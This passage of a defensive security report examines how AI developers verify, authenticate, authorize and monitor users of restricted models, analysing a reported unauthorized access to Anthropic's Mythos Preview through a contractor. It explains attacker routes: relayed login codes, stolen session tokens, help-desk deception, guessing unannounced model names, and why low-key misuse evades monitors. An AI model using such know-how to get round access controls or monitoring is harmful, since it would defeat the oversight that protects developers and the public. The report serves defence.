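Applicants in that position have little recourse, because OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical fault in its verification process. It then removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It has not described the fault, so outsiders can't tell whether any impostor benefited.

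Researchers must also trust somebody with their identity documents. TechRadar reported that some Claude users feared Anthropic would keep their IDs and use them for other purposes. Anthropic says it uses the data only for verification and doesn't copy the images from Persona's systems. Hudson Rock's final objection is that Persona still holds a collection thieves would want. Desai prefers digital credentials that prove one fact, such as nationality, without revealing the rest of a passport. Few countries have widely adopted these credentials, and his company would benefit if more did.

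A few anecdotes can't show how often the programmes refuse honest people, but even a fairly accurate check would refuse many. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people apply, 50 of them impostors, and the check catches 80 percent of impostors but wrongly refuses 3 percent of honest applicants. It would refuse 40 impostors and about 300 honest applicants, and admit the other 10 impostors. To estimate the real rates, a developer would have to find out who the applicants were in a sample of those it refused and a sample of those it approved.

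## Tests of authentication, authorization and monitoring

A developer usually checks a customer's identity once, at sign-up, and then relies on authentication, authorization and monitoring to keep intruders away from a restricted model. Google and Microsoft have measured how well extra login checks protect real accounts. There is less evidence for authorization and monitoring, and much of it comes from incidents in which a control was missing.

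### Why a passkey fails on an impostor's site

A passkey is a pair of mathematically linked keys. Suppose the engineer at Larkfield, the invented hospital software firm, creates one to log in to Tallowmere, the invented developer of heron-2. The engineer's device makes the pair for a single web domain, tallowmere.example. It gives Tallowmere the public key and keeps the private key to itself. Logging in then takes four steps:

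1. Tallowmere's server sends the browser a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the domain of the page it is showing.
3. The device looks for a private key made for that domain. If it has one and the engineer approves, it signs the challenge and the domain.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key on file.

An impostor might lure the engineer to tallowmere-login.example, a perfect copy that relays everything to the real site. At the second step, the browser reports the impostor's domain, so the device finds no matching key and signs nothing. Even if the engineer is fooled, they have no secret to type in or read out over the phone.

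A six-digit code doesn't have this protection. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) points out that the app generating the code can't detect which site the user is visiting. An impostor can therefore log in by entering the code on the real site before it expires.

Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4), finalized in 2025, a login method that relies on typing in a code doesn't count as phishing-resistant. At the middle of NIST's three assurance levels, a service must offer a phishing-resistant option. At the highest level, users must log in with a phishing-resistant method whose private key can't leave its device. Many passkeys don't qualify for the highest level because they sync between a user's devices through a cloud account. Syncing keeps people from being locked out when they lose a phone, but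 some password managers also let users share a passkey, so an insider could lend access to friends.

### Field results on login checks

Doerfler and her colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts in early 2018. Google had responded to each suspicious login with an extra check. The table shows the percentage of attempts that failed.

| Extra check | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
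|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100 | 100 | Both of two attempts |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Code by text message | 100 | 96 | 76 |
| Code to a backup email address | 100 | 92 | Not reported |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100 | 26 | 50 |
| Naming the last login location | 100 | 10 | Not reported |

Questions about the user worked poorly against phishing, probably because the phishers had already asked for the answers on their page. Phone prompts worked better than texted codes. Doerfler and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt shows the location and type of the device trying to log in, which gives the user a chance to notice a stranger.

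The perfect score for security keys rests on very few attempts. Its margin of error against phishing is 28 percentage points, consistent with a sample of about a dozen, so the data alone can't rule out a true rate in the seventies. The stronger reason to trust security keys is that they don't produce a credential an impostor can use.

The rates also count intruders who gave up. Phishers skipped 45 percent of the phone prompts, presumably to look for an easier check or victim. Someone who wants one particular model has more reason to persist, so the rates for targeted attacks are the better guide to restricted models, although they cover only 214 accounts.

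About half of honest users also failed to sign in when they met a check, though 97 percent got into their accounts soon afterwards. People who had chosen two-factor login, and so expected to be asked, passed 76 percent of phone prompts, compared with 35 percent for ordinary users on a familiar device. A developer can reasonably expect the few thousand users of a restricted model to be as well prepared as the two-factor users.

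A later study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), examined Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Specialists reviewed a sample of the accounts by hand, and the researchers scaled the results up to all users. They estimated that intruders had compromised 1.0071 percent of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079 percent of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22 percent.

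The accounts were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and organisations that turn on multifactor login may also be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. A second sample partly addresses this problem because it consists of 7,861 protected accounts whose correct passwords attackers had obtained and tried. The extra check failed for 1.44 percent of them, or about 113 accounts. Texted codes failed 1.66 percent of the time, and Microsoft's own app failed just under 1 percent of the time. Meyer and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, do not report separate results for passkeys or security keys.

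Even a 1.44 percent success rate is a concern for a restricted model, because attackers need only one account. If about 5,000 people had access to Anthropic's top tier, as the limits on membership would allow, attackers with all their passwords could expect to get into about 72 accounts.

Newer figures are just as high but mostly reflect crude attacks. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multifactor login can block over 99 percent of identity-based attacks. But Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) reports that more than 97 percent of those attacks were bulk password guessing. A check that stopped all the guessing but only two-thirds of the remaining, more skilful attacks would still block 99 percent overall.

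Large companies can now roll out phishing-resistant login almost completely. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put the company's own coverage at 99.97 percent in July 2026. Intruders have therefore had to look for ways to avoid the login. Virtualization Review found that, among attacks that got past multifactor login, thieves stole session tokens with malware about ten times as often as they used fake login pages.

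### Stolen sessions and deceived help desks

A passkey protects only the login, so malware on an engineer's laptop can still copy the session token that the browser uses afterwards. According to Google's *Protecting cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026), software alone cannot reliably prevent this, because the malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its tokens.

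To reduce session theft, Google ties the session to the device. A security chip in the laptop creates a key pair whose private half can't leave the chip. The server issues tokens that expire quickly, and renews them only when the browser proves it still has the private key. A thief can copy a token but can't renew it, so the copy soon stops working. Chrome now does this by default for Google's business customers on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026). Other websites have to add support themselves. Google reports a "significant reduction" in session theft without giving a number.

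Grimes (2026), in *I Love Device-Bound Session Credentials, But They Are Still Phishable and Hackable*, warns that the method does not stop every attack. Because it ties a session to the machine that logs in, an impostor who logs in by relaying a code gets a session tied to their own machine. Device binding therefore works best together with a passkey. Neither stops malware that stays on the engineer's laptop and sends requests from there.

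API keys need different protection because the programs that use them can't tap a physical security key to log in. Many organisations have gaps in multifactor coverage for such automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Kirk recommends capping how much each key can spend and accepting it only from a known range of IP addresses. If Larkfield restricts its key to the office network, a copied key won't work anywhere else. This restriction is harder to apply at a contractor whose staff work from home.

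An impostor can get around a passkey by calling the help desk, claiming to have lost a phone, and asking it to register a new phone. If the help desk agrees, the impostor can then log in with a valid passkey. NIST's guidelines require a service to notify the account holder after a recovery, which gives the real employee a chance to object. An employer can also call back on a number it already has, or ask the employee's manager to confirm the request. Tallowmere could block newly registered passkeys from opening the restricted model heron-2 for a day. The delay would give the real owner time to read the notice, though it would inconvenience a few employees who had really lost their phones.

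### Permission for each person and each model

Authorization has to stop people with genuine logins from using models they aren't allowed to use. In the simplest correct design, Tallowmere keeps a list of permitted models for each person, and every list starts empty. The server checks each request against that person's list and refuses it if the model isn't there.

The main drawback is upkeep, since 300 people and 5 models make 1,500 permissions to decide on and review. Companies save effort by giving permissions to groups, such as "everyone who rates answers". This is safe as long as each group's permissions name specific models. The raters at Brackenhill, Tallowmere's fictional contractor, could use heron-3 because their group had a blanket permission.

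Keeping a list of permitted models for each caller also lets the server refuse a request without revealing that the model exists. A server that searches its full catalogue before checking permission gives one refusal for names that don't exist and another for names that are off limits. It is better to search only the caller's list. If heron-3 isn't on that list, the caller gets the same reply as for a made-up name.

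The refusal for a real but secret model has to match the refusal for an invented one in every detail, including how long it takes. If the server takes 40 milliseconds to refuse the real model and 5 to refuse the invented one, a program can tell which is real. The menu of available models should come from the same personal list. Tallowmere's internal log can still record the true reason for each refusal, since its security team needs to know when somebody has asked for a real but secret name.

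Most of the evidence that such permissions work comes from cases where they were missing or too broad. Outsiders reached OpenAI's o1 and the OBR's forecast because nothing checked whether they were allowed access. Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers "consistently take advantage of unnecessary privileges, persistent access, and weak identity governance", but this is a security vendor's summary of what it has seen, and it doesn't measure how many intrusions narrower permissions would prevent. A developer can test its own system more directly by logging in with an ordinary account and requesting every model that the account shouldn't reach.

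### Contractors and vendor environments

Even if Tallowmere's permission lists are perfect, it can lose control of access at Brackenhill, where someone else decides who gets a login. Three further rules limit the damage.

Access should expire unless somebody renews it. If Brackenhill's managers must confirm each worker every 30 days, a worker who leaves at a random point in the cycle keeps access for 15 days on average, even if nobody closes the account. Without an expiry date, the account may stay open for years. Shorter periods are safer, but managers who must approve a long list every week soon stop reading it.

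Separate environments keep a mistake in one project from exposing another. If Brackenhill's raters work in a system that connects only to heron-2, guessing heron-3's name won't give them access to it, whatever permissions their accounts have. Separation takes more work because Tallowmere has to build, update and monitor each system, so it makes most sense for the few models that would do the most harm if the wrong people got access.

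Each worker also needs a personal account. If 30 raters share one login, an outsider who obtains the password looks like another rater, and removing one person's access means changing the password for everyone. Shared accounts also weaken all the other controls, because the server can't apply individual permissions to someone it can't identify.

After the Mythos Preview intrusion, Cal-CSIC advised California's public bodies to examine their dependence on outside service providers and expose fewer administrative pages to the internet. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that companies must set stricter limits on who can reach their most vital systems. Neither offered data on how well such limits work.

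### What a log can reveal

Repeated refusals are the clearest sign of guessing, but whether an alert catches them depends on what it counts. In the OBR case, a program requested one address 520 times before anyone uploaded the forecast. An alert that counted different refused addresses would have missed this, because the program tried only one. An alert for 20 refusals of any kind would have gone off within about half an hour, more than 18 hours before the upload.

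Server logs can also show requests for link previews, which usually identify the messaging app that made them. In the OBR's logs, the NCSC counted 298 preview requests from WhatsApp and 17 from Discord before the Chancellor finished speaking. A preview request for the address of an unannounced model would suggest that somebody was sharing the link.

Decoys produce fewer false alarms, since honest users have no reason to request them. Tallowmere could invent several plausible model names, connect them to nothing and raise an alert whenever someone requests one. If there are d decoys and one real model, and a guesser tries these equally plausible names in random order, the chance of hitting a decoy before the real model is d/(d + 1). Three decoys give a 75 percent chance of early warning, and nine give 90 percent.

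That chance doesn't depend on how many other names the guesser considers. Decoys therefore still work when leaks have cut the possibilities to ten, too few to trigger an alert set at 20 refusals. They fail against an insider who already knows the real name. Tallowmere can also leave a decoy API key in a private code repository. Anyone who tries the key reveals that they have been reading the files.

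An account's first use of an unannounced model deserves its own alert. Tallowmere knows exactly who is supposed to be testing heron-3. If there are ten testers, a successful request from an eleventh account means the permission check has failed, and the security team can find out on the first day. This takes little more than comparing the list of testers with the list of accounts that used the model, but it requires personal accounts.

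Unusual locations and traffic volumes are weaker signals. A session that moves from Ohio to Jakarta within an hour is suspicious, but a laptop farm can hide the change of location. An account that suddenly sends a hundred times its normal traffic is also suspicious, but a reseller can hide the increase by spreading requests over many accounts.

### Why ordinary-looking use is hard to detect

An intruder with a valid login who makes modest, harmless requests behaves almost the same as an honest user. A security team can lower its threshold for suspicion, but then it will mostly flag honest users. Suppose 5,000 people have access to a model, one account has an intruder in it, and a monitoring program each day flags 1 percent of honest users and has a 50 percent chance of flagging the intruder. It would raise about 50 false alarms a day, and only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.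 Checking every flag at 20 minutes each would take nearly 17 hours of work a day.

The Discord group that used Mythos Preview without permission built simple websites with it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Building such websites isn't malicious, so a clean record of misuse doesn't show that nobody got in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was one of illicit distillation. The Discord group was using Mythos Preview during that period, but the report deals with malicious activity. To catch such users, monitoring has to check who is using the model as well as what they are using it for.

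### Monitoring and customers' privacy

Monitoring requires records, and some customers don't want their AI company to keep any. Banks, hospitals and law firms often use commercial models under "zero data retention", under which the company analyses each request and then discards it. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks on these customers' requests, and it can keep the content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

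Checking each request separately misses attacks split into harmless-looking pieces. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such theft is hard to spot without watching traffic over time.

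Anthropic first tried storing all prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform, starting on 9 June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers complained they couldn't use the best models with sensitive information.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, and send it to the customer's security team. No Anthropic employee reads the conversations. According to Pogorelec,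 the cloud provider runs the system on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in November.

The arrangement moves much of the work to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but the customer pays for storage and its security team must now handle the alerts (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). A large bank can do this easily, but a small firm might leave the alerts unread.

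The system also depends on the customer being honest. If a thief steals Larkfield's key, Larkfield is the right party to warn. But a fraudulent customer that passed the identity checks would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether the company would also act on a flag that the customer ignored. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, which may reduce this risk.

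Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 while they waited for the new system. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the stored records it had just described as necessary for effective detection. Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate for the new safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much the compromise weakens security. OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August, according to Willing.

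### Standards that protect weights more fully than use

The best-known security standard for AI developers, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, is about theft. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing an employee and getting a spy hired. It defines five security levels by the opponent each should stop, and the third is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. It advises developers, among other things, to keep the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, reduce the number of people with access and run an insider-threat programme.

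Developers have built on this work. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its recommended protections against theft to RAND's levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter security, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, that standard did not have to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders.

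Limits on data transfer and two-person approval do little to stop someone from using a model without permission. At 32 kilobytes a second, stealing one terabyte of model weights would take about a year, but an intruder who only sends prompts could still receive three ten-kilobyte answers every second. Two-person approval is practical for copying weights, which happens rarely, but impractical for individual prompts. It would also be practical for adding people to a restricted model's access list, making it harder for one careless or deceived administrator to let an outsider in.

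The strictest published rules on use, such as OpenAI's hardware-key rule and Anthropic's background checks, apply mainly to customers. A contractor's staff can have equally sensitive access, and a developer could hold them to the same rules.

### The Mythos Preview intrusion, control by control

The table applies these controls to the reported chain of events. The costs are rough judgements, and several answers depend on details that Anthropic hasn't published.

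| Reported link | Control | Likely effect | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group knew Anthropic's naming habits | Random addresses and model names | Stops a guess, unless the insider could look up the name | Low | Strong arithmetic, but it assumes an outsider |
| A contractor's login opened the vendor environment | Passkeys or hardware keys | None if the contractor logged in willingly | Moderate: keys, support and lockouts | Strong against phishing, which the main accounts don't mention |
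| The contractor still had access | Access that expires | Little, because the person was reportedly a current employee | Low | Sound reasoning, but a poor fit |
| Other members used that access | Device-bound sessions and approved IP addresses | Stops a copied token, but not requests that the contractor ran for friends | Moderate, and awkward for remote staff | Sound mechanism, with no published figure |
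| The vendor environment led to Mythos Preview | A separate environment for each project | Breaks the chain, unless the contractor's project involved Mythos | High: duplicate systems | Follows from the design |
| The server accepted the request | Permission for each person and model | Breaks the chain, unless the contractor was entitled to use Mythos | Low to moderate: lists to maintain | Follows from the design, and o1 shows that the fault occurs |
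| The group guessed the location | Alerts for refused names, and decoys | Early warning if the group guessed wrong several times | Low, plus staff to respond | Good arithmetic, but the number of guesses is unknown |
| Someone outside the approved list used a new model | An alert on each account's first use | Discovery on the first day, if workers had personal accounts | Low | Follows from the design |
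| The use continued for two weeks | Monitoring for misuse across sessions | Probably none, since the group made simple websites | High: storage, staff and privacy | No published detection rate |

Setting permissions for each person and model offers the most protection for its cost. It would have stopped the group whether they guessed an address or changed a model name, as long as the contractor had no right to use Mythos Preview. A first-use alert would be a cheap backup in case somebody set the permissions incorrectly. Stronger logins have by far the best field evidence, but they would probably have made little difference in this case.

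Whether alerts for wrong guesses would have helped depends on how many guesses the group made, and accounts differ. Information Security Buzz writes that the group had "apparently made many attempts" before it succeeded, and that it gained access on the day of the announcement. If both statements are right, the attempts came within a few hours, and an alert would have helped only if someone was ready to respond that day. Other accounts mention a single educated guess, in which case there might have been no failed attempts to trigger an alert.

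The hardest case for a defender is a contractor who was entitled to use Mythos Preview and ran requests for friends. The first-use alert would have shown an approved name, and device binding would not have stopped the friends from messaging their questions to the contractor. A personal account would at least have put the contractor's name on every request, which might discourage contractors who fear losing their jobs.
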